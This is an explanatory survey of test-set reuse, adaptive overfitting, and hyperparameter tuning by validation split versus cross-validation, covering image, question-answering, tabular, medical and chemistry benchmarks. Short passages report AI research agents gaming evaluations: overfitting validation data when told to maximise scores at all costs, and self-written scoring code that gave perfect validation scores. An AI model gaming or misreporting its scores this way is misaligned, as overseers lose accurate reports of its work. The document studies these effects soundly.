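If years of reuse had led models to overfit a benchmark's test set, the best published models should do much worse on new test data, and the newest should lose the most. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by repeating the original procedures for collecting and labelling images. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and used them to score models from a decade of research.

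| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
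| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. To find the cause, Recht and colleagues divided the difference into three parts. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its error on the populations they came from:

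$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

The drop combines the effect of adapting to the old test set, the difference between the two populations, and chance in drawing the new test set. Chance is too small to explain the drop, because the 95% interval for 10,000 images extends at most about one point on either side.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.11 on the new ImageNet ones, so later, more accurate models tended to lose less accuracy. Adaptation would probably have made later models lose the most, since their inventors had more old scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore concluded that their new images were slightly harder. They note, however, that adaptation could have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

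Recht and colleagues built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs. The difficulty of the images depended heavily on their selection frequency, which is the share of workers who picked an image as matching its label. Models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the new set had matching selection frequencies, but 2.1 points higher when it contained only the most frequently selected images.

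Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was flawed. About ten workers had seen each image, so its measured selection frequency was noisy. They compare this to tossing ordinary coins ten times each and keeping only those that land heads every time. The kept coins look like trick coins, but about half will land tails on the next toss. Similarly, some new images had a high measured selection frequency by luck and were harder than the originals.

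"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" remeasured selection frequency, the share of workers who judge that an image matches its label, with 40 workers per image. The average was 80.7% for the new ImageNet-v2 images and 85.2% for the original ImageNet validation images. After correction for bias in the frequency measurements, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained. Adaptive overfitting may account for some of that remainder, but it can't account for most of the original drop.

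### Evidence from competitions and question answering

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, usually splits each test set at random into a public part, which determines the scores competitors see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winners. Competitors can adapt only to the public part, so the difference between a model's scores on the two parts measures overfitting directly, without the need to build a matching test set.

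*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) analysed 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within two points, and was negative about as often as positive. Five competitions had larger differences, but all had unusual test data. For example, one had a private test set of 100 items, and another had about 4,000 items from only seven people.

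The best submissions are the most likely to have adapted to the public part of the test set, so Roelofs and colleagues also examined the top 10%. In one of the four largest competitions, which had 24,532 submissions, the top 10% scored about one point higher on the public part than on the private part. That gap is small when ranking very different methods but larger than many published improvements. The study's results suggest that a test set should have at least 10,000 items to protect against this kind of overfitting.

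*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of the platform, is less reassuring and gives examples of public scores that were far from the private ones. But some were chosen because they had the largest gaps on the platform, so the examples show that overfitting can happen but not how common it is.

Language models for question answering gave a similar result to the image networks. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues built a new Wikipedia test set and ran more than 100 submitted models on it. The scores differed from the originals by an average of 1.5 points, and models that scored one point higher on the original test set scored, on average, 0.92 points higher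 on the new one. The scores lay very close to a straight line, whereas adaptive overfitting would have made the new scores level off as the original ones rose.

The same models lost an average of 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews, while people who answered the same questions lost at most 3.0. The models had fitted to Wikipedia text rather than to one test set, which supports Søgaard and colleagues' view that a change of source is the larger problem.

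### Why rankings can survive when scores do not

Rankings depend on differences between methods, and any error that affects all methods equally cancels out. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen with harder images. Each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill $s$, and the model is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the model's accuracy is

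$$\Phi\Big(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Making the images harder raises $\mu$ and lowers every accuracy, but a model with more skill still scores higher.

Suppose two models have accuracies of 90% and 95%, and a new test set lowers both by 0.5 on the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$. Their accuracies fall to about 78% and 87%. The models keep the same order, but the gap between them grows from 5 points to 9. This is close to the pattern on CIFAR-10.

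The model represents a network's skill as a single number. This assumption is less plausible when two methods are good at different things, and the CRF layer that helped on one news source and hurt on another may be an example. Rankings are also more stable between models whose scores are far apart than between models with similar scores. On the new ImageNet images, the fourth-place model moved to first and the first-place model fell to third. Their original scores had differed by only 0.4 points.

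Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when everyone tunes on the test set. On each of five small or medium-sized tasks, they compared eight models in 30 runs. Each run used a new split and 30 random settings per model. They chose the best setting by its score on the validation set or on the test set. The last two columns count the models that overtook another when they tuned only the overtaking model on the test set, and when they tuned all eight on it.

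| Task | Examples available | How much test-set tuning raised the average score (points) | Overtook another model, one model tuned on test | Overtook another model, all tuned on test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 4,000 | 0.72–1.56 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.08–0.18 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 2,767 | 1.26–2.81 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
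| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 4,076 | 0.99–1.58 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 9,594 | 0.20–0.85 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Fregonara and colleagues found that tuning on the test set raised every model's score by a similar amount, so the ranking hardly changed when all the models were tuned this way. The only two changes in ranking were between models whose scores differed by much less than the variation between runs. The comparison is unfair if only some of the models are tuned on the test set. The study tried only 30 random settings at a time, and a search that learns from earlier scores, as a whole field does over ten years, could overfit more.

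Researchers have several explanations for why reusing test sets has done little damage. Blum and Hardt suggested that people mostly respond to clear improvements over the previous best, which limits what they learn from the test set. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) points to the number of classes, which is 1,000 in ImageNet. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points to the similarity of the models, which leaves fewer accidental differences to exploit.

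Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested another explanation, that successful recipes are short. A few words, such as an architecture's name and a learning rate, can't carry much information about thousands of test items. They had AI agents develop models on eight datasets using validation scores, then summarised each recipe in 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a new agent that had only the training data. The new agents largely matched the original performance. When the researchers gave the first agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the agents overfitted, and new agents following the summaries did not reproduce the gains.

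These explanations may not hold for benchmarks that report many scores. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the test set has to be much larger in the worst case when a leaderboard ranks models by many criteria, because many more submissions can then be "best" at something. They also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks, with up to 32,768 submissions each. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score, the attacker won on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed per-task results for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. It is unclear how often ordinary development comes close to such an attack.

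### Fresh, hidden and multiple test sets

Random splits or cross-validation on an old benchmark can reveal that a system's lead depends on one particular test set, as they did for the Stanford tagger. But they can't fully undo a field's adaptation to the benchmark, because researchers chose their methods partly by scores on the old test items, and reshuffling spreads those items across the new training and test sets.

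A fresh test set removes this problem, but researchers have to rerun the older methods on it. A new model scored on the new ImageNet images would be at a disadvantage of about 12 points against an old model's published score. Miller and colleagues could score more than 100 question-answering models because SQuAD's organisers had required entrants to upload their programs. Without saved models, researchers would have to retrain the older methods instead of quoting their published scores.

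Holding test data back at the start is easier than creating more later, as the matching error in the ImageNet replication showed. For one-off events such as stock prices, creating more later may be impossible. Recht and colleagues describe the ideal as collecting one large set, dividing it at random into two test sets and hiding one for several years, but they knew of no such reserve for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions and turning the old one into validation data after each round.

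Søgaard and colleagues recommend several independent test sets from different sources, or adversarial splits where that isn't feasible. With several sources, a researcher can use Demšar's tests to check whether a method wins on most of them, and can see where it fails. Hidden test data from the original source doesn't allow this comparison, but it is better for checking whether a field has overfitted to the shared split, because a drop in the score can't come from a change of source.

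## Should hyperparameters be tuned on one validation split or by cross-validation?

Researchers use held-out data both to choose hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and to report a final score. Either task can use one split or cross-validation. For example, a researcher might tune by five-fold cross-validation and then report accuracy on a fixed test set. A fresh test set gives a fairer final score because the winning setting was chosen for its high validation score, which tends to overstate how well the model performs on new data.

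### Why the winning validation score is too high

Suppose a researcher tries 50 settings that all have a true accuracy of 80%, and scores each on 400 validation images. Each score has a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 50 scores will be about 84.5%, which is 2.25 standard errors above the accuracy that setting will have on new images.

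| Settings tried | Excess with 400 validation images (points) | With 1,600 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

Trying ten times as many settings raises the excess by only about a third, while using four times as many validation images halves it. In practice, some settings are too bad to score highest, so the excess is usually smaller than in the table.

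The excess also depends on whether the settings share a validation set. As in a paired comparison of two methods, shared error cancels out, and only the part that differs between settings affects which one wins:

$$\text{excess}\approx c_T\,\text{SE}\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two settings, and $c_T$ is the average maximum of $T$ draws from a standard normal distribution (2.25 for 50 draws).

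Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024) worked out how the standard error and the correlation depend on the design when samples are large, in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*. The next table applies their results to 2,000 labelled images, with 20% held out for validation in each split. It assumes 50 equally good settings and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of two settings on the same image.

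| How the researcher scores each setting | Training runs per setting | Standard error (points) | Correlation between settings | Excess of the best score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed split | 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| A new random split for each setting | 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| The same five random splits | 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| The same five folds (cross-validation) | 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

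Cross-validation more than halves the amount by which the winning setting's validation score overstates its performance, but doesn't eliminate it. Drawing a new split for each setting makes the overestimate larger, because some settings then get easier validation data than others.

### When noise picks a worse setting

In these examples, noise distorts the score but doesn't lead to a worse choice, because all the settings are equally good. When settings differ in quality, noise can also make the researcher choose a worse one. Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot described this problem in a 2010 paper on overfitting in model selection. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), Cawley and Talbot showed with synthetic data that a search can keep improving the validation score while performance on new data gets worse. Their evidence from real data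 was more limited.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer looked for the same effect in seven published collections of tuning runs. They distinguish the gap, which is the difference between the winning setting's validation error and its true error, from "overtuning", which happens when the search replaces an earlier winner with a setting whose true error is higher. The gap can be large without overtuning, because the best setting can win with an inflated score.

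Excluding the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved on the first setting, about 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. Overtuning was rare in some collections but affected more than half of the runs in others.

In 14,400 runs on small tabular datasets, five-fold cross-validation reduced the gap by 0.020 compared with a single split, averaged over three performance measures. It reduced the loss from choosing the wrong setting by 0.006. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 helped more, reducing the gap by 0.026 and the loss by 0.010.

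### What nested cross-validation corrects

Nested cross-validation keeps the inflated validation score out of the final result. With 1,000 photographs and 50 settings, it works as follows:

1. Set aside one outer fold of 200 photographs.
2. Divide the other 800 into five inner folds of 160, and score every setting by cross-validation on them.
3. Train a model on all 800 photographs with the best setting.
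4. Test this model on the 200 photographs from step 1.
5. Do the same for the other four outer folds and average the five test scores.

The best inner score is too high, but the researcher uses it only to choose a setting, and makes that choice without using the outer photographs.

Suppose the labels are coin tosses, so that no method can be expected to be right more than half the time. If the 50 settings make unrelated guesses, the best ordinary cross-validation score will be about 53.6%, while the nested score will average about 50%.

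Nested cross-validation evaluates the whole learning procedure, including the search, but doesn't help the researcher find a better setting. The search may select a different setting in each of the five outer folds. To get a model to use, the researcher runs the search once more on all 1,000 photographs. Eve and colleagues point out that the final score should include any loss from a noisy search, since anyone who uses the procedure will have that loss too.

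A researcher who stops training when accuracy on the outer fold peaks has tuned on the test data, even if the learning-rate search was properly nested.

A large, untouched test set serves the same purpose as the outer loop of nested cross-validation and requires far fewer training runs. The outer loop is mainly useful when there are too few examples to set aside a large enough test set.

### Three ways to tune an image classifier

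Buturović tested whether cross-validation is worth using for the search itself when the models are deep networks. The experiment compared three ways of scoring each trial, where a trial is one combination of settings:

- a fixed split, with 80% of the images for training and 20% for validation in every trial;
- a reshuffled split, with a new random 80/20 division for each trial;
- five-fold cross-validation, with the same folds in every trial.

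The three tasks were detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, separating malignant or premalignant skin lesions from benign ones, and classifying everyday photographs from Tiny ImageNet into 200 classes. Buturović used ResNet-18, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, for all three and repeated the X-ray experiment with a vision transformer.

The search covered the learning rate, augmentation, dropout, the number of epochs and several other settings. It ran 50 trials on the medical tasks and 30 on Tiny ImageNet, using earlier scores to choose the next combination. Buturović then retrained the model with the best combination on the whole sample and tested it on 21,348 X-rays, 2,003 skin images or 10,000 photographs. For each sample size, there were five random samples of images, each run with five seeds (three for Tiny ImageNet), which gave 25 or 15 paired comparisons.

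The main outcome was the absolute difference between the winner's validation and test ROC-AUC. The table shows how much smaller this gap was with cross-validation and how the test score changed.

| Task and network | Images in the sample | Reduction in gap, against fixed split | Reduction in gap, against reshuffled split | Change in test ROC-AUC, against fixed split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, ResNet-18 | 100 | 0.116 | 0.150 | +0.051 |
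| X-rays, ResNet-18 | 300 | 0.030 | 0.080 | +0.012 |
| X-rays, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.041 | +0.005 |
| X-rays, ResNet-18 | 3,000 | 0.012 | 0.025 | +0.002 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 100 | 0.109 | 0.106 | +0.007 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 300 | 0.041 | 0.072 | +0.005 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.037 | +0.001 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 3,000 | 0.017 | 0.017 | +0.003 |
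| X-rays, transformer | 100 | 0.109 | 0.130 | +0.058 |
| X-rays, transformer | 300 | 0.042 | 0.060 | +0.021 |
| X-rays, transformer | 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.039 | within 0.003 |
| X-rays, transformer | 3,000 | 0.011 | 0.024 | within 0.003 |

Cross-validation had the smaller gap in all 24 comparisons. After a strict correction for multiple comparisons, its advantage was still significant in all 12 comparisons with the reshuffled split and in 8 of the 12 with the fixed split.

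The large effect at 100 images is unsurprising because the validation split then has only 20 X-rays. About five of them show pneumonia, so the score depends on how the model ranks those five against the other fifteen.

The choice of method affected test performance much less. On skin lesions, no two methods differed by more than 0.009 at any sample size. On X-rays, cross-validation seemed to find better settings with only 100 images, though the evidence is uneven. The 95% interval for the ResNet-18 gain was 0.014 to 0.088, but the transformer's interval included zero. With 1,000 images or more, cross-validation was at most 0.005 better than either kind of single split.

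On Tiny ImageNet, the gaps differed by at most 0.003 between methods. With 10,000 images, the winners classified 61.7% of the test photographs correctly with either kind of single split and 62.2% with cross-validation. Sample size can't fully explain this, because cross-validation reduced the gap by at least 0.011 on the medical tasks with 3,000 images but made no real difference on Tiny ImageNet with 2,000. An average over 200 classes is probably steadier than a score for one rare class. Tiny ImageNet was also unusually easy to transfer to, because its photographs come from ImageNet, on which the network was pretrained.

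Buturović gave each method the same number of trials, so cross-validation used about five times as many training runs. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 50 cross-validated trials are better than 250 trials on one split. By the calculation above, the extra trials would increase the inflation of the winning validation score by about a quarter, but they might also include a better setting.

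### A new validation split for every trial

Buturović found no reason to reshuffle the validation split. The fixed split had a smaller average gap in 11 of the 12 medical conditions, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in six of them. However, Nagler and colleagues had found that reshuffling often leads to better models.

The experiments used samples of 500, 1,000 or 5,000 rows from ten large tabular datasets with two classes each. Each search tried 500 random settings for one of four learning algorithms, including a small neural network, and the chosen setting was tested on 5,000 other rows. With ROC-AUC as the score, reshuffling a single validation split brought test performance close to that of ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with far fewer training runs. Reshuffling the cross-validation folds made little difference, because each setting is evaluated on every row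 anyway.

Their explanation is that similar settings tend to score too high or too low together on a fixed split. If the split happens to favor a poor region of the search space, every setting in that region can beat every setting near the true optimum. Reshuffling, which draws a new split for each trial, gives the settings near the optimum separate chances, and one of them is likely to score well.

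Reshuffling the split helps only under certain conditions. If the noise is almost the same for all settings, a fixed split shifts all the scores up or down together and leaves the best setting unchanged, so reshuffling adds noise to a search that would have worked. Nagler and colleagues' proof and simulations both indicate that reshuffling is most useful when many settings are nearly as good as the best and the noise is weakly correlated between them. On real data, however, they found that reshuffling usually made the results worse for small samples when the metric was log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

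The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Buturović mainly measured how accurate the validation score was, while Nagler and colleagues mainly measured how good the chosen setting was. Schneider and colleagues measured both in Nagler and colleagues' data. For a single split scored by ROC-AUC, reshuffling widened the gap by 0.055 and reduced the loss from choosing the wrong setting by 0.006. Reshuffling therefore gives a slightly better model but a much more misleading validation score.

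Buturović also measured test ROC-AUC, and neither kind of split was consistently better. But with 100 images, the intervals for this difference extended at least 0.05 on either side, so the experiment could not have detected a benefit of 0.006. The search was also ten times shorter, and the models were pretrained image networks.

Some researchers may be reshuffling the split between trials without knowing it. Nagler and colleagues checked 12 tuning tools and found that nine keep the split fixed. The official examples for the other three were unclear or inconsistent, and some of those examples draw the split inside each trial without setting a seed.

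### Tuning old methods as carefully as new ones

In metric learning, networks learn to place similar images close together, so that a program can find matches even for classes that were not in the training data. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim report that most papers in the field used half of the classes for training, the other half for testing and none for validation. Researchers checked the test score at intervals during training and published the best one.

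Musgrave and colleagues compared 14 methods with the same network and the same tuning effort. They divided the training classes into four groups and ran four-fold cross-validation for each of 50 hyperparameter settings, always validating on classes the network had not seen. They then trained ten times with the best setting and tested on the usual test classes. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

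| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Triplet loss (2006) | Best of the 14 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 59.7% | 55.8% | 60.2% |
| Cars | 69.8% | 65.7% | 74.7% |
| Products | 69.3% | 67.3% | 71.7% |

In this comparison, the largest relative improvement over the contrastive loss was 7%, whereas published papers had often claimed to more than double its performance.

Cross-validation was not the only reason for the correction. Earlier authors had often compared new methods on strong networks with old methods on weaker ones, or had copied poor results for the old methods from other papers. One widely quoted version of the triplet loss used a margin of 1, although the best value is about 0.1. The experiment is good evidence for tuning every method equally and keeping the test classes out of the hyperparameter search, but a single validation split might have done almost as well. The ten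 final runs all used the same folds and test classes, so their confidence intervals cover only the randomness of training.

### Research agents that pick the best validation score

AI agents that develop models automatically can try far more solutions than a person can, which makes a noisy validation score a bigger problem. *Agent Laboratory* (2025) uses a typical design in which the agent holds out a random 20% of the training data, scores each version of its code on that part and submits the best-scoring version.

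Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, studied this problem on 30 past Kaggle competitions. They cite earlier work in which choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of runs that earned a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Competitors cannot choose by test score, but the gap shows how much a system can lose by selecting on the wrong score.

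In the usual set-up, the agents choose their own validation method, such as five-fold cross-validation, and report their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues instead used one fixed split, with 80% of the data for training, 10% for scoring solutions during the search and 10% for choosing the final one. The agents never saw the labels of the two 10% parts, and a separate program calculated the scores.

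| Time allowed | Average leaderboard percentile, agents score themselves | Average leaderboard percentile, fixed hidden split |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 |

The gains are somewhat smaller in the paper's text, at 13.0 and 18.4 points. Without the fixed split, two more days of search brought no improvement.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame noise in the evaluation rather than overfitting. If the agents had overfitted the data that guided the search, choosing the final solution on the other 10% should have worked much better, but it made little difference. They warn that overfitting could still appear when agents have more computing power.

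The result is not enough to argue against cross-validation or reshuffling, because the experiment took control of the split, the labels and the score calculation away from the agents all at once. Some of the agents' own scoring code had also contained bugs, one of which produced perfect validation scores whatever the split. A search that relies on such a score will keep building on a broken solution, even with more folds or more validation data.

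## When is cross-validation still the better choice?

Cross-validation is most useful when there are few labelled examples, training takes little compute, the expected difference is small, the claim is about a method rather than one trained model, or there is no official test set. Several of these conditions often hold together in medicine, chemistry and work on tabular data. In many cases in these fields, however, ordinary random folds give misleading results, usually because training and test records come from the same patient or period.

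### Few labelled examples: medical images

In medical image segmentation, a program outlines an organ or tumour on a scan, and an expert has to draw the correct outline for every training and test case. The usual score is the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the two outlines on a scale from 0 to 1.

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, read all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading medical image analysis conference. More than half reported no measure of variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. For the 77 papers with enough information, the researchers estimated the missing intervals from past competition results. The median interval was 0.03 wide, while the best method's median lead over the runner-up was 0.01.

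Those intervals make the leads look weaker than they are, because two methods tested on the same scans share much of their error. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) allowed for this by estimating from other datasets how closely two methods usually agree, then calculated the probability that the top method in each paper was not really better than the second.

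| | Classification papers | Segmentation papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers that tested for significance | 13% | 10% |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |
| Test set needed to support a gain of 0.01 | at least 8 times the median | 10 times the median |

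These probabilities are not a count of false claims. They rely on borrowed figures for agreement, although other plausible figures gave similar results. They cover only the choice of test images, so claims about training methods are even less certain. The field has not yet agreed on how to report this uncertainty. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared common interval methods on 24 tasks as groundwork for guidelines.

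If a hospital has 300 labelled scans, a fixed split that holds out a fifth tests on 60, close to the median in the table. Five-fold cross-validation tests on all 300, which is much better but still only about half of the roughly 620 needed to support a gain of 0.01.

Five-fold cross-validation is the default in nnU-Net, a widely used program that configures and trains a segmentation network for any new dataset. Users can save time by training on one split, but *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019) warns that this gives less reliable estimates and may lead to a worse configuration. It also notes that users can keep the five models and average their predictions, which should work better than retraining one model on all the data.

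The first paper on the program, *nnU-Net* (2018), compares its cross-validation scores with scores on a competition's hidden test set. The developers submitted only once, although the rules allowed several attempts, and the scores largely matched. The paper attributes an exception, on brain-tumour scans, to differences between the training and test data.

*nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald et al., 2024) compared 19 methods on six datasets using five-fold cross-validation, with the same folds for every method. Most of the newer designs did not beat the original nnU-Net. One newer design had gained attention for its Mamba layers, a recent type of network component. Removing these layers from one version of it changed the average Dice score by at most 0.24 points out of 100 on any dataset.

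They also asked which datasets can separate good methods from bad ones. On BTCV, a set of 30 abdominal scans, one method's score varied more between folds than the average scores varied between methods. This is a useful warning, but it understates how well the dataset can detect differences between methods. Each fold has only six scans, and a hard fold lowers every method's score, so much of the variation between folds cancels when methods are compared on the same folds.

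Isensee and colleagues recommend five-fold cross-validation over small home-made test sets. They add that a method can still overfit to the dataset it was developed on, even with cross-validation, so the final comparison should ideally be on datasets that weren't used in development.

### Cheap training: tables of data

Models for tabular data, such as customer records or laboratory measurements, can often be trained in seconds or minutes. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 models on 51 tabular datasets. It repeats three-fold cross-validation ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 examples, which gives 30 test scores. On larger datasets, where chance affects the scores less, it uses three repeats, which give nine.

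Each of those training parts is tuned separately, with 201 settings and eight inner folds. On a small dataset, one tunable model therefore needs 30 × 201 × 8 = 48,240 fits. The whole study involved training about 25 million models, which took roughly 15 years of computing time. Isensee and colleagues report 9 hours per run for the original nnU-Net. At that rate, 48,240 fits would take one processor about 50 years.

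Earlier tabular benchmarks were much less thorough. Of the 13 that Erickson and colleagues reviewed, five used a single test split for every dataset, and nine tuned on a single validation split.

TabArena also tests replacing the inner cross-validation with one validation split. Every model's performance dropped, and the ranking shifted towards models that already combine several predictors. Part of this effect probably comes from averaging, since TabArena combines the eight models from the inner folds into one predictor. The experiment therefore supports using cross-validation to get the best performance from each model, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from better-chosen settings.

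A successor benchmark, BeyondArena, covers 142 datasets from about a hundred examples to over a million. Purucker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, reduce the number of splits step by step as the data grow:

| Training examples | Design | Test scores per method |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | Three-fold, 20 times | 60 |
| 500 to 2,500 | Three-fold, 10 times | 30 |
| 2,500 to 250,000 | Three-fold, 3 times | 9 |
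| More than 250,000 | Three-fold, once | 3 |
| Over 1.25 million examples in total | One split, 250,000 for testing | 1 |

Later rounds of cross-validation add little precision. With 300 examples, an accuracy of 80%, and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' errors on the same example, one round of three-fold cross-validation has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Ten rounds reduce it to 1.71 and twenty to 1.67, and more rounds cannot bring it below 1.63.

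Repeated folds matter most for conclusions about a single dataset. TabArena has a reduced version with one split per dataset, which Purucker and colleagues note gives a comparable ranking on average because errors on different datasets tend to cancel. For individual datasets, they chose a small set of splits that preserves each dataset's ranking. These splits take about a fifth of the full computation and give per-dataset results 2.3 times as stable as those from one split.

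*TabAbax* (2026), a November report on a new tabular model, uses both benchmarks. TabArena fixes all its splits in advance (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026), so researchers can quote its published scores just as they would with a single official split.

### Small differences and no official split

The Penn-Helsinki corpus of Early Modern English contains texts from 1500 to 1712 with hand-marked grammar. In *Penn-Helsinki Parsed Corpus of Early Modern English*, Kulick, Ryant and Santorini (2021) published the first parser results on the corpus and had to choose their own split. The corpus has more than 1.7 million words but only 232 source texts, so one unusual text could distort the score on a small test set.

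They made eight splits, each with about 90% of the words for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing. They kept all files from one text together and balanced the three periods of the corpus within each part. Of the 232 texts, 209 were in a validation or test set at least once.

One experiment compared two ways of representing words. BERT was pretrained on modern English, while ELMo, an older type of model, was pretrained by the researchers on early modern English. The parser scored 90.53 out of 100 with ELMo and 89.86 with BERT. The standard deviations across the eight splits were 0.69 and 0.77, about as large as the difference between the scores. An unpaired t-test on these figures gives t ≈ 1.8, which is not significant.

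The parser with ELMo won on every split. Kulick and colleagues' t-value is 6.05, because the same splits were hard for both parsers and a paired test removes that shared variation. The Nadeau–Bengio correction for overlapping training data would lower it to about 5.0, still far above the significance threshold of 2.36. A single split would have shown a difference of roughly the right size, but not whether other texts would reverse it.

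Research on graph neural networks, which learn from data such as citation links, had relied heavily on a few standard splits. In 2018, Oleksandr Shchur and colleagues compared four well-known networks on 100 random splits, with 20 weight initializations for each. The ranking of the networks changed considerably between splits of the same dataset, and simpler networks could beat more elaborate ones when all were tuned equally carefully. The Open Graph Benchmark later chose an official split with ten seeds. A fixed split makes sense for its larger datasets and for splits that imitate a real use, but repeating runs with different seeds can't show whether the ranking would change on another split.

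### Claims about a method: molecular properties

Chemists use machine learning to predict properties such as solubility when deciding which molecules to make. In *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning*, Ash, Wognum and colleagues (2025) liken a single split to a laboratory experiment with a single replicate, and recommend against comparing methods that way.

For datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, they recommend:

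1. Repeat five-fold cross-validation five times, with the same folds for every method, to get 25 scores each.
2. Change the random seed along with the split.
3. If the method needs tuning, divide each training part once into training and validation data instead of running a full nested cross-validation.
4. Compare the methods with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which accounts for the shared folds, followed by Tukey's test for each pair.
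5. Report how large the difference is and whether it would change a decision.

The last step compared models on 2,173 compounds with measured solubility. A neural network found 17 percentage points more of the soluble compounds than a decision-tree method (interval 15 to 19 points), and the two methods' "soluble" predictions were correct about equally often. A chemist using the tree method as a filter would discard many more good candidates.

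The protocol's weak point is the claim that its 25 scores are independent enough for these tests, even though their training sets overlap. Under the Nadeau–Bengio correction, the standard error should be about 2.7 times what 25 independent scores would give. That correction may be too severe here, because Ash and colleagues found reasonable agreement between their variance estimate and the more demanding nested method of Bates and colleagues. A difference that remains significant after the correction is safe to report, but one that is significant only without the correction needs support from other datasets.

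Burns and colleagues also used Tukey's test in their molecular study, but with a different design. They kept each benchmark's published test set so that others could compare results, and trained each model five times with different seeds. For neural networks, the seed also determined which molecules went into the validation set for early stopping. For random forests, the seed changed only the randomness inside the method.

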